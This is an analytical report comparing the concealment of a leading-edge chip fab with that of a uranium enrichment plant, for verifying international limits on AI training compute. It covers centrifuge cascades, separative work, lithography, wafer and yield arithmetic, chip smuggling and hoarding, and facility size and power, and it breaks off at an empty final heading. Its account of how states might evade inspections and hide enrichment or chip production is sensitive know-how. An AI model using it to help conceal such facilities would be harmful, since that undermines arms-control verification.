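# Hiding a leading-edge chip fab compared with hiding a uranium enrichment plant

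## What an enrichment plant and a chip fab do, and what it means to hide one

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, in uranium. Slightly enriched uranium is used as fuel for power reactors, and highly enriched uranium is used in the explosive core of nuclear weapons. Semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, build electronic circuits on discs of silicon. They supply the processors on which companies train and run large AI systems. The two industries have little in common technically, but writers on arms control compare them because a state needs enriched uranium (or plutonium from a reactor) to build a bomb and large numbers of advanced chips to train a large AI model.

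Several proposals for international limits on AI would have inspectors track every advanced chip from the fab onwards. That plan fails if a state can run a secret fab. Their proponents mostly think no state could do so, at least for now, whereas states have built centrifuge plants in secret.

### From uranium gas to enriched uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Commercial plants raise the uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for reactor fuel, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's explainer *Uranium Enrichment*. Weapons need at least 90 per cent, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The isotopes are chemically identical, so no reagent can separate them. Plants instead use the difference in their mass, which is about one per cent.

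A separate conversion plant first turns uranium oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at convenient temperatures. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium.

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder, or rotor, that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that the spin presses the uranium gas against the wall while diffusion spreads it back out, leaving the heavier molecules slightly more concentrated at the wall. A circulation along the length of the rotor then carries the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom, which greatly increases the separation. Two streams leave the machine, one a little richer in uranium-235 than the feed and one a little poorer.

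Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, as measured by its separation factor. This is the ratio of uranium-235 to everything else in the richer stream, divided by the same ratio in the poorer one, and for centrifuges it is typically 1.2 to 1.5. One machine is therefore no use alone, so engineers connect many into a cascade. Machines side by side make up a stage, and adding more lets the stage handle more gas. Stages in series raise the enrichment, with each passing its richer stream up to the next stage and its poorer stream back down. Wood and colleagues estimate that reaching weapons-level uranium takes only 30 to 40 stages, even with first-generation machines. The first complete cascade that Iran tested, in April 2006, had 164 centrifuges.

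The industry measures the work of a machine or a plant in separative work units (SWU). The separative work ΔU depends on the feed F, the product P and the waste W, and on the share x of uranium-235 in each:

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The function V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. Separative work is the "value" of what comes out minus the value of what went in. It is not a quantity of energy, though people often mistake it for one.

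A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas at a time and can flush it in under an hour. An operator can therefore feed a cascade's reactor-grade product back in at the bottom and begin making weapons-usable uranium within days, using the same machines in the same building.

Wood and colleagues judge that a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial facility, and that it uses little power and leaks little gas. The abstract of a conference paper, *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons*, describes clandestine plants as "virtually impossible to detect with technical intelligence tools", which do not include informants and defectors.

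### From silicon wafer to AI chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a film of insulator, metal or some other material. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. In lithography, a scanner projects the pattern for one layer onto the resist, and a developer washes part of the resist away to leave a stencil. An etching machine then cuts into the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Inspection machines look for defects and check that the new pattern lines up with the one beneath it, because a fault at this stage can ruin the chip. The process then repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute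 for AI Policy and Strategy. At the end, the manufacturer tests the chips and cuts the wafer up. The share of chips that work is called the yield.

Chipmakers call each generation of this process a node and name it with a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The length once roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip, but now a smaller number means only that the circuits are denser. In this report, "leading-edge" means about 5 nm and below, and "mature" means 28 nm and above.

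How dense the circuits can be depends largely on the light in the scanner. The usual rule of thumb is

R = k × λ / NA

where R is half the spacing of the finest lines that one exposure can print, λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics accept, and k is a process factor that in practice is around 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nm and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which brings NA to 1.35. That gives lines of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33 in the standard machines, which gives about 12 nm. A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns than the formula suggests by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, at a cost in time and yield. Chipmakers can reach the 7 nm class in this way. They normally print leading-edge chips with EUV.

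Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners, in good part because the physics makes them hard to build. Air and glass absorb light at 13.5 nm, so the light has to travel in a vacuum and the optics have to be mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into plasma. According to IAPS, bringing the technology to market took €6 billion and 17 years of research and development, and a single machine costs up to nearly $400 million.

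A finished processor must be packaged with fast memory to become an AI chip. Training a large model means moving enormous amounts of data between processor and memory, and ordinary memory is too slow. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and mount the stacks beside the processor in a single package. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates almost all advanced processors, also dominates packaging. A state with a secret fab would therefore also have to get HBM and packaging in secret.

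Anyone hiding a fab has to solve dozens of hard manufacturing problems in private, or buy the solutions from someone who might talk, whereas an enrichment plant poses one hard problem and some easier ones, such as making pumps and obtaining hexafluoride. A cascade is one difficult machine copied many times, so a hall with half its cascades running does about half the work. A fab needs dozens of different difficult machines, and it makes no chips if one type is missing and has no substitute. Equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion that IAPS gives as the cost of a new fab.

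### What a state might hide, and from whom

A hidden fab is a violation only if an agreement requires states to declare their fabs. An agreement that only capped the size of training runs in known data centres would leave a secret fab legal. The most detailed draft that does cover fabs is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, members would have to place every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a declared and monitored facility.

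Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would monitor new AI chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared facility, and would make sure that nobody sets up an unmonitored supply chain. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the governing council's consensus, and the council could also cap total annual output, so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

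A state could cheat on rules like these in three ways, and people who say a plant "can be hidden" do not always specify which one they mean.

A state could hide that the plant exists. This is what people usually mean by a secret plant, and it has mattered most in nuclear history. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations and inspections, called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It at first designed them around declared plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, but several in which those safeguards missed undeclared plants. Governments later strengthened the rules because Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a weapon despite inspections.

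A state could instead admit to the plant and hide what it makes. A declared enrichment plant can switch from reactor fuel to weapons material without new machines. A declared fab can similarly switch from smartphone chips to AI chips, because some of the same processes make both. Scher and colleagues write in one place that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to tell from the outside, and in another that AI chips are easy to tell from other chips by their large HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Both claims can be true, because an inspector could identify an AI chip from its design or finished package, but an analyst could not identify one from a satellite photograph. The HBM is added only at the packaging stage, so a bare processor leaving the fab lacks the most obvious sign that it is an AI chip.

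Finally, a state could admit to the plant and its product but lie about the quantity. Baker says a state could do this at a fab by under-reporting the output of declared machines or by running undeclared ones. To detect under-reporting, he suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply that log production. To detect undeclared machines, he suggests inspections that look for them and compare the building with its declared design, in case it has a secret room. In both cases, inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its claimed output and monitor what passes through its gates. These measures all require inspectors to know where the fab is.

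### The claim that nobody could hide a fab

In a table note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Elsewhere they explain that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips and that inspectors could track critical equipment such as EUV scanners, which they think would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production "for years". This depends on no other way of making chips becoming viable, and they worry that highly capable AI systems might help someone find one.

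Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could conceal a data centre holding 5,000 AI chips, and that it could train a large model across many such sites. They would therefore track the chips themselves, starting at the fab. If a state can hide the fab as well, the tracking has no reliable starting point.

Scher and colleagues make the same claim in more detail. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. As of 2025, most AI chips were made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably ran in only two or three plants. They call this chain "hard to clandestinely replicate", but caution against overstating the point because China has a domestic supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of this passage without that qualification.

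Koopmanschap and Barten make the boldest and most recent claim. They write that covert fabs today "cannot produce frontier AI chips", because the complexity and size required make building them infeasible, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. They concede that their claim weakens over time. If developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power, a violator needs fewer or simpler chips, and a covert fab becomes feasible. This doesn't trouble them much, because they think hidden data centres would evade inspectors before hidden fabs did.

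These statements are less independent than they look, because Aaron Scher is the first author of two of the three works, and Koopmanschap and Barten take the structure of their analysis from one of them. The argument also confuses how hard a fab is to build with how easy it is to detect. Only a few companies can make these chips, even working openly with enormous budgets, which is good evidence that a newcomer would struggle but much weaker evidence that others would notice the attempt. Centrifuges are also hard to build, yet enrichment plants produce few signs that outsiders can detect. To show that a fab cannot be hidden, someone has to show that what makes it hard to build (its size, the number of machines, and the dependence on a few suppliers) also leaves traces that outsiders can detect.

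Baker is more guarded. In an appendix on how inspectors could verify a state's declarations of its AI chips and the machines that make them, he allows that a state could "theoretically" produce chips in secret at undeclared fabs. He does not say how likely that is. He gives three ways to look for such a fab:

- States use their national technical means, that is, their own satellites and other remote collection, to look for signs of construction.
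- Inspectors monitor the sales of the companies that supply fabs, looking for purchases of materials or machines that no declared fab accounts for.
- Inspectors demand access to a particular suspicious site, a procedure known as a challenge inspection.

He offers this as an illustration, not a policy, and he mostly chose methods with close precedents in nuclear arms control, reasoning that states have already shown they can accept them. Challenge inspections settle existing suspicions, so finding an unknown fab depends on the other two methods (and on whistleblowers, whom Scher and Thiergart would add). Monitoring suppliers works only while the fab's suppliers are companies that inspectors can monitor. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ways to evade each method they propose. For the tracking of AI hardware through customs records,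 they list local manufacture and the use of older chips.

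## How much a hidden plant would have to produce

Smaller plants are harder to find, whatever method inspectors use, and a state that wants to cheat has no reason to build a bigger plant than it needs. The size of the plant it has to hide therefore depends on how much it needs to produce.

### Enough uranium for a bomb

The IAEA's benchmark is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. Producing that amount from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU), according to published estimates.

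Fordow, a plant that Iran built into a mountain near Qom, shows how few centrifuges a hidden plant can need. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that the plant would hold about 3,000. By public estimates, Iran's first-generation centrifuge produces a little under one SWU a year, so the whole plant would have needed about two years to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. Starting from reactor-grade uranium would have taken much less time, because most of the separative work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment.

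A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year. Fordow would have had to run for about forty years to fuel one reactor for one year, so Western governments argued that it made no sense as a civilian plant. A bomb programme needs only a tiny fraction of the enrichment capacity of a civilian nuclear industry, little enough to fit in a few halls.

### From chips to wafers

The equivalent sum for a fab is simple:

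wafers = chips wanted / (chips per wafer × yield)

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient unit because analysts already count AI hardware in H100s. A standard 300 mm wafer holds 72 chips of about the H100's size (814 mm²), according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance*.

Yield is harder to estimate. Cerebras gives about 0.001 defects per square millimetre for TSMC's 5 nm process, or 59 defects across the 72 chips. If defects land at random, the share of chips with none is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the defect density. That gives 44 per cent, or about 32 flawless chips per wafer. Cerebras markets its wafer-sized processor as tolerant of defects, so it has no reason to understate their density. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* assumes half that density for the same family of processes, and calculates that a wafer of another large Nvidia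 chip holds 47 flawless chips and 21 with defects. At that lower density, a wafer would hold about 48 flawless H100-size chips.

Many defective chips are also usable, because designers put more cores on a large processor than the finished product needs and the manufacturer switches off the faulty ones. Fifty good chips per wafer, a yield of about 70 per cent, is therefore a reasonable estimate for an experienced fab.

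At that rate, 100,000 chips take 2,000 wafers, or 167 a month for a year. A million chips take 20,000 wafers, or about 1,700 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's Terafab* puts one phase of a modern leading-edge fab at around 20,000 wafer starts a month. A phase that size would start enough wafers for 100,000 chips in three days and for a million in a month.

A secret fab's yield would probably be below 70 per cent, at least at first. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) notes that yields usually start low on a new process and rise as the fab refines it. It cites reports that Samsung's first 3 nm process began at 10 to 20 per cent, while TSMC's began at 60 to 80 per cent. Companies usually quote such yields for a standard test chip, and a chip as large as the H100 is more likely to have a defect. A 10 per cent yield leaves about seven good chips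 per wafer.

| Chips wanted in a year | Wafers a month at 50 good chips each | Wafers a month at 7 good chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 167 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,700 | 12,000 |

Even with a terrible yield, 100,000 chips would take only about 6 per cent of the capacity of one commercial phase. The yield would have to fall below 1 per cent before they needed the whole phase. A fab on an older process would also need more wafers for the same computing power. As with uranium, a secret programme can need very little output by the standards of the open industry, so the size of TSMC's plants is a poor guide to the size of a secret one.

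This calculation covers only the processor. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, an H100 has one processor and five or six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, depending on the version. A hundred thousand finished chips would need at least half a million stacks, each containing several memory chips. Memory chips are made in a different kind of fab, so the state would have to hide a second plant that makes far more chips, or get the memory elsewhere.

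### The smallest fab that works

If a fab shrank in proportion to its output, 167 wafers a month would make it about 120 times smaller than a commercial phase. It doesn't, and the scanner shows why. The time that a batch of wafers spends under EUV light is

scanner hours = wafers × EUV layers / wafers per hour

TSMC's 5 nm process is commonly reported to use 14 EUV layers, and ASML claims that a standard scanner of that generation exposes about 160 wafers an hour. At those figures, one scanner could print every EUV layer on 2,000 wafers, enough for 100,000 chips, in 175 hours, or just over a week. A million chips would take about ten weeks. Even at half that speed, to allow for breakdowns and slower exposures, the scanner would be idle for most of the year.

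Commercial practice is consistent with this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Factory to Rule Them All* (2026) gives about 20 EUV scanners for a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, or one scanner for every 5,000 wafers. An investor website is not the best authority on this, but the figure is plausible. On the assumptions above, 12 scanners could handle that load if they ran continuously, and a real fab would need more because scanners have downtime.

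A hidden plant would need a whole scanner even if it used only 3 per cent of the machine's capacity. It would also need at least one of every other type of machine on the line, because each wafer needs all of them whether the plant makes 167 wafers a month or 20,000. Some types need duplicates. For example, copper ruins unfinished transistors, so fabs keep the machines that handle it apart from those that work on the early layers. A line with only one machine of each type also stops whenever any of them breaks down.

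Such a line could make roughly 1,000 wafers a month. This assumes that each wafer visits the busiest machine ten times and that this machine handles 20 wafers an hour, so the line finishes two wafers an hour before allowing for downtime. Both inputs are guesses, and a badly balanced line could do much worse. The estimate is within the range of pilot lines, which chipmakers use to try out a process before mass production and which typically make hundreds to a few thousand wafers a month. At 50 good chips per wafer, 1,000 wafers a month would yield 600,000 chips a year.

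So a fab has a minimum size, and a state that wants 100,000 chips a year needs less than the smallest fab could make. It would have to acquire and hide much the same line as a state that wanted several times as many. The required output starts to determine the number of machines only as it approaches a million chips a year. There is a minimum cost too. If cost fell in proportion to output, a fab for 167 wafers a month would cost 1/120 of the $10–20 billion for a commercial one, or roughly $80–170 million, which is less than the price of one EUV scanner.

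A cascade also has a minimum number of stages, but every stage uses copies of the same machine, so the minimum size is much smaller than a fab's. The number of centrifuges at Fordow follows fairly directly from how much uranium a state might want from it, while the number of machines in a small fab depends mostly on the process.

### How many chips would matter

No one has agreed on a significant quantity for chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of thousands of AI chips for several months as the large-scale activity that states would want to oversee. Proposed treaties mostly limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Limits in the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collect differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The strictest, in MIRI's draft agreement, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations,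 and two others set the limit at 10²⁷.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, the number of chips that would reach each limit in a year is easy to work out:

| Limit on training (operations) | H100s running for a year | Wafers to make them |
|---|---|---|
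| 10²⁴ | 80 | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 16 |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 1,600 |

If the strictest limit is the right one, a violator needs only 80 chips, which is two wafers' worth. Nobody would build a secret fab for that, because there are many easier ways to get 80 chips, so the difficulty of hiding a fab hardly matters. At the loosest limit, the violator needs nearly as many chips as in the 100,000-chip example, and control of the fabs matters a great deal.

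A state that wanted to match the leading developers would need far more chips than it would take to cross a legal limit. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took approximately 25,000 processors to train, and that experts expect the number to reach possibly millions by 2030. GPT-4's processors were mostly A100s, each about a third as fast as an H100, so some 8,000 H100s could have done the same work. A comparison in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that xAI, one of the leading American developers, had computing power equivalent to very roughly 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Making that many H100s in a year would take about 1,100 wafers a month.

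An agreement that worked would stop the leaders from growing, so a cheat would not have to match their growth. It would need only enough chips to do something that everyone else had given up. That number depends on how efficiently developers can use the chips, and it falls as algorithms improve. A reasonable range today is from thousands to several hundred thousand chips. The lower end is far below what even the smallest fab could make in a year.

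### Chips that nobody has accounted for

Outsiders do not know where all of the world's existing AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

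The bound is loose. A chip without a publicly known owner may be in an ordinary company's server room, and the million such chips are unlikely to all belong to one buyer. Inspectors with access to Nvidia's sales records would also know more than Epoch does. On the other hand, a chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch had located only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large facilities.

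Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can move without the authorities noticing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates of the same flow:

- For chips leaving legitimate channels, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for cases that nobody had caught. Its central guess was that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gave a median of about 530,000.
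- For chips arriving in China, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume that each might handle. This gave about 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what has gone undetected. The detection rate in the first could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and Epoch says the evidence is not enough to determine where in that range it falls. Two cases account for most of the known total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

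If China joined an agreement, its government could find and declare many of the chips that were smuggled past American customs, so those chips are not necessarily hidden in the sense that matters for a treaty. The estimate does show that hundreds of thousands of chips can be smuggled despite active enforcement by the United States, the home country of the company that designs them.

Guesses about how many chips would escape an actual agreement fall in the same range. One MIRI researcher guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents under the institute's own draft, but says that nobody knows. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million would be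 about 300,000, and this number would rise as the stock grows. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one commenter cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, though according to a reply this figure does not allow for detection.

These numbers are all uncertain, but most are larger than the 100,000 chips that a small secret fab might struggle to make in its first year.

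### Hoarding chips instead of making them

This suggests that a state planning to cheat would set chips aside before it tried to build a fab. Buying the chips would also cost a fraction as much as building a commercial fab. Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case work out at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so 100,000 would cost $1.8 billion, or up to $3.6 billion if smugglers charge double. The buyer gets finished products with the memory attached and doesn't need engineers who can get a new process to work.

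The state could also hoard unpackaged processors and memory instead of finished chips, which would leave only the packaging to do in secret. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, built up stocks of unpackaged processors and high-bandwidth memory, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. It bought much of the memory before export controls on memory took effect. The processors came largely from TSMC through intermediary companies, although export controls already barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

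A state that already has declared fabs could also divert part of their output. The 2,000 wafers needed for 100,000 chips are less than 1 per cent of what a commercial phase processes in a year. Inspectors who only compared the wafers going in with the chips coming out would miss a loss of that size, because yield can easily vary by more than that. To detect it, they would have to count and track the wafers, including the scrap. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of inspection, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, is highly feasible and could be ready within a year.

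Inspectors would have to determine carefully where a declared plant ends. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, US regulators treat two buildings at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, as separate fabs, but an overhead track carries wafers between them and they are effectively one fab for production.

However, once an agreement is in force and inspectors follow every new chip from the fab to a declared data centre, a state can add to its hoard only by theft or diversion. It therefore has to decide to cheat before it signs, and to guess how many chips it will eventually want. A government that signed in good faith and changed its mind five years later would find it harder to build a hoard.

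A hoard of chips also wears out. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while manufacturing capacity can supply new chips for many years. It therefore recommends stricter controls on sales of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips. A state could make the hoard last longer by leaving some chips switched off, but it would then have less computing power.

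China's response to export controls is the closest thing to a real test of which option a state prefers. Chinese companies stockpiled parts and bought smuggled chips while also making their own. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has run tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI processor at SMIC, many times the 2,000 in the example above. No treaty barred China from making chips, and it did not have to hide its fabs, so the case provides little evidence about whether a secret fab is practical. It does suggest that stockpiles can cover a temporary shortage and that a state will want its own production if it expects the restrictions to last.

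For the first few years of an agreement, then, hidden or diverted chips are the more likely form of cheating, and a secret fab is a poor investment. A fab becomes more worthwhile as the hoarded chips wear out. A state with 500,000 secret chips that each last five years would need 100,000 replacements a year. At 50 good chips per wafer, that is 167 wafers a month, and the state would have to hide a complete production line to make them.

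## Buildings, power, water and heat

A fab that makes 1,000 wafers a month is tiny by industry standards, but it still needs more floor space than a secret enrichment plant, many times the electricity, and a steady supply of pure water, gases and fresh air that centrifuges mostly do without. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rely on this difference in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, arguing that the world could halt AI chip production because of the "cost, size, and fragility" of chipmaking. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring for new fabs, but they give no figures.

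### How small an enrichment plant can be

The first enrichment plants were enormous. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. It employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under a single roof, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures come from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), as quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Kemp adds that by the 1960s a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would have fitted in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

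Other estimates are similar. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, estimates that a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's second design, the P-2, would cover about 500 square metres and use about 200 kilowatts. It could produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

Levin, Batch and Von Halle (1960), in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, a once-secret study from Oak Ridge, describe a bigger plant that makes 50 kg a year. With the centrifuges of the time, it would have needed 2,400 machines, half an acre of ground (about 2,000 square metres), 3 megawatts and at least 450 staff. With a better machine that they expected within three years, it would have needed half as many machines, half the ground, 1 megawatt and at least 160 staff. They concluded that such a plant would be difficult to detect, especially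 in an industrial country. This is useful support for the later estimates because it comes from outside the Princeton research group where Kemp and Habib both worked.

The floor area of an enrichment plant depends heavily on how good its centrifuges are. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, estimates that Pakistan's first design, with a rotor 2 metres long and 10 centimetres wide, performs 2 to 3 SWU a year. A 1990s machine from the European company Urenco performs 40, and its successor about 100. Producing one significant quantity in a year takes 5,000 SWU, which would require about 2,000 of the Pakistani machines or 50 of the newest Urenco ones. The states that have built centrifuge plants in secret used older designs, so a realistic floor area is a few hundred to a few thousand square metres.

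Enrichment plants that supply power reactors are far larger. The US government planned one in Ohio with 36 hectares under roof and about 2,500 staff. A pilot fab is the fair comparison for a small secret enrichment plant.

### Fordow and the strikes of 2025

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used documents from Iran's nuclear archive to date the start of construction at Fordow to as early as 2002. According to those documents, Fordow was meant to turn low-enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for at least one or two bombs a year.

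By public accounts, Fordow has two halls roughly 80 to 90 metres underground, connected to the surface by tunnels, with room for 16 cascades in total. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that the plant's 3,000 centrifuges need about 3,000 square metres, because each machine takes up about one square metre at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Iran designed the underground halls at Natanz for around 50,000 centrifuges, but the halls lie only a few metres below the surface.

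Even an enrichment plant that gives off little heat needs air for its staff, and at Fordow the openings for that air gave attackers a target. On 22 June 2025, American aircraft dropped twelve of the largest US bunker-busting bombs on the plant. The Pentagon said they were aimed at two ventilation shafts that led down towards the halls. Satellite images showed the holes in the ridge but not the condition of the centrifuges. Iran Watch presumes that many broke at Fordow and at Natanz, which Israel had attacked on 13 June, either from direct hits or because the shaking or a sudden loss of power wrecked the spinning rotors.

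Images taken since then have been better at showing activity than at showing its purpose:

- By early 2026, Iran had built roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and at Isfahan, another nuclear site, so satellites could no longer see what was happening inside. It had also buried tunnel entrances at Isfahan under soil, according to Israel National News' *New satellite footage shows Iran taking steps to protect Isfahan nuclear site*.
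- In March 2026, Israel bombed a complex that it linked to weapons development. Iran has since cleared rubble and made repairs there, according to a Hebrew article, ynet's *תמונות הלוויין חשפו* (2026).
- In July, another Hebrew article, ynet's *העבודות באתר האיראני הסודי, והחשש* (2026), reported almost no visible activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. Work continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz.
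- In September, Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time.
- In late November, i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) described yet another site. The images did not establish what it was for or link it to the nuclear programme.

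Analysts have six years of satellite images of Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site, which show paving, reinforced entrances and excavated rock. Because they see no other activity, they infer that Iran is not yet enriching uranium there. Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* reports that they could not confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the site. Inspectors could settle such questions, but Iran had not let them return to the bombed sites.

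### What a fab needs

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so engineers design the building to keep the air clean. Fans above the ceiling push filtered air down through the cleanroom, the hall that holds the chipmaking machines. The air passes through a perforated floor and returns to the fans along the sides of the building. The sub-fab, a full storey beneath the cleanroom, holds the vacuum pumps, chillers and power supplies that serve the machines. A cleanroom of 5,000 square metres therefore needs a building with several times that floor area.

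The fab recirculates most of its air, but the exhaust from the machines contains toxic and corrosive gases. The fab has to treat and release this exhaust, draw in the same volume of fresh air, filter it, and bring it to an exact temperature and humidity.

Outside the cleanroom, a water plant removes nearly everything dissolved in the tap water, because the fab rinses each wafer many times. Making an advanced wafer takes very roughly 10 cubic metres of water. Tanks hold oxygen, argon and hydrogen. A large fab also uses around 50,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour to keep air and moisture away from the wafers, so gas companies usually make it on site, in a tall column that separates it from liquefied air. A substation supplies electricity day and night.

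The EUV scanner is the most demanding machine in the building. A standard one is about the size of a bus and weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML ships it in about 40 freight containers. It draws more than a megawatt, several times as much as Habib's whole centrifuge plant. Very little of that power reaches the wafer, because the laser that turns tin droplets into plasma is inefficient, only a small part of the plasma's light has the right wavelength, and every mirror on the way absorbs about a third of the light that hits it. Cooling water must carry away the waste heat.

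TSMC planned Fab 18, its main 5 nm site, with about 160,000 square metres of cleanroom for about a million wafers a year. At that ratio, a phase that starts 20,000 wafers a month would have about 40,000 square metres.

A pilot line needs more space relative to its output than a full-scale fab. Rapidus, a Japanese company that is trying to make 2 nm chips, had connected more than 200 machines for its pilot line by mid-2025. If each machine takes 25 to 50 square metres, including the space around it, 200 machines need 5,000 to 10,000 square metres of cleanroom. This is consistent with the cleanroom area of about 12,000 square metres at imec, a Belgian research centre that develops new chip processes.

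The same method gives an estimated electrical load of nearly 20 megawatts. If the machines draw 40 kilowatts each on average, 200 of them draw 8 megawatts, and the EUV scanner adds more than 1 megawatt. The fans, chillers and water plant typically use about as much again. A small fab uses far more electricity per wafer than a large one, because the pumps and fans have to run whether or not there are wafers on the line. Scaling by output would therefore give too low a figure. At around 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, which is plausible for an advanced commercial fab, 1,000 wafers a month would take less than 3 megawatts.

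### The two plants side by side

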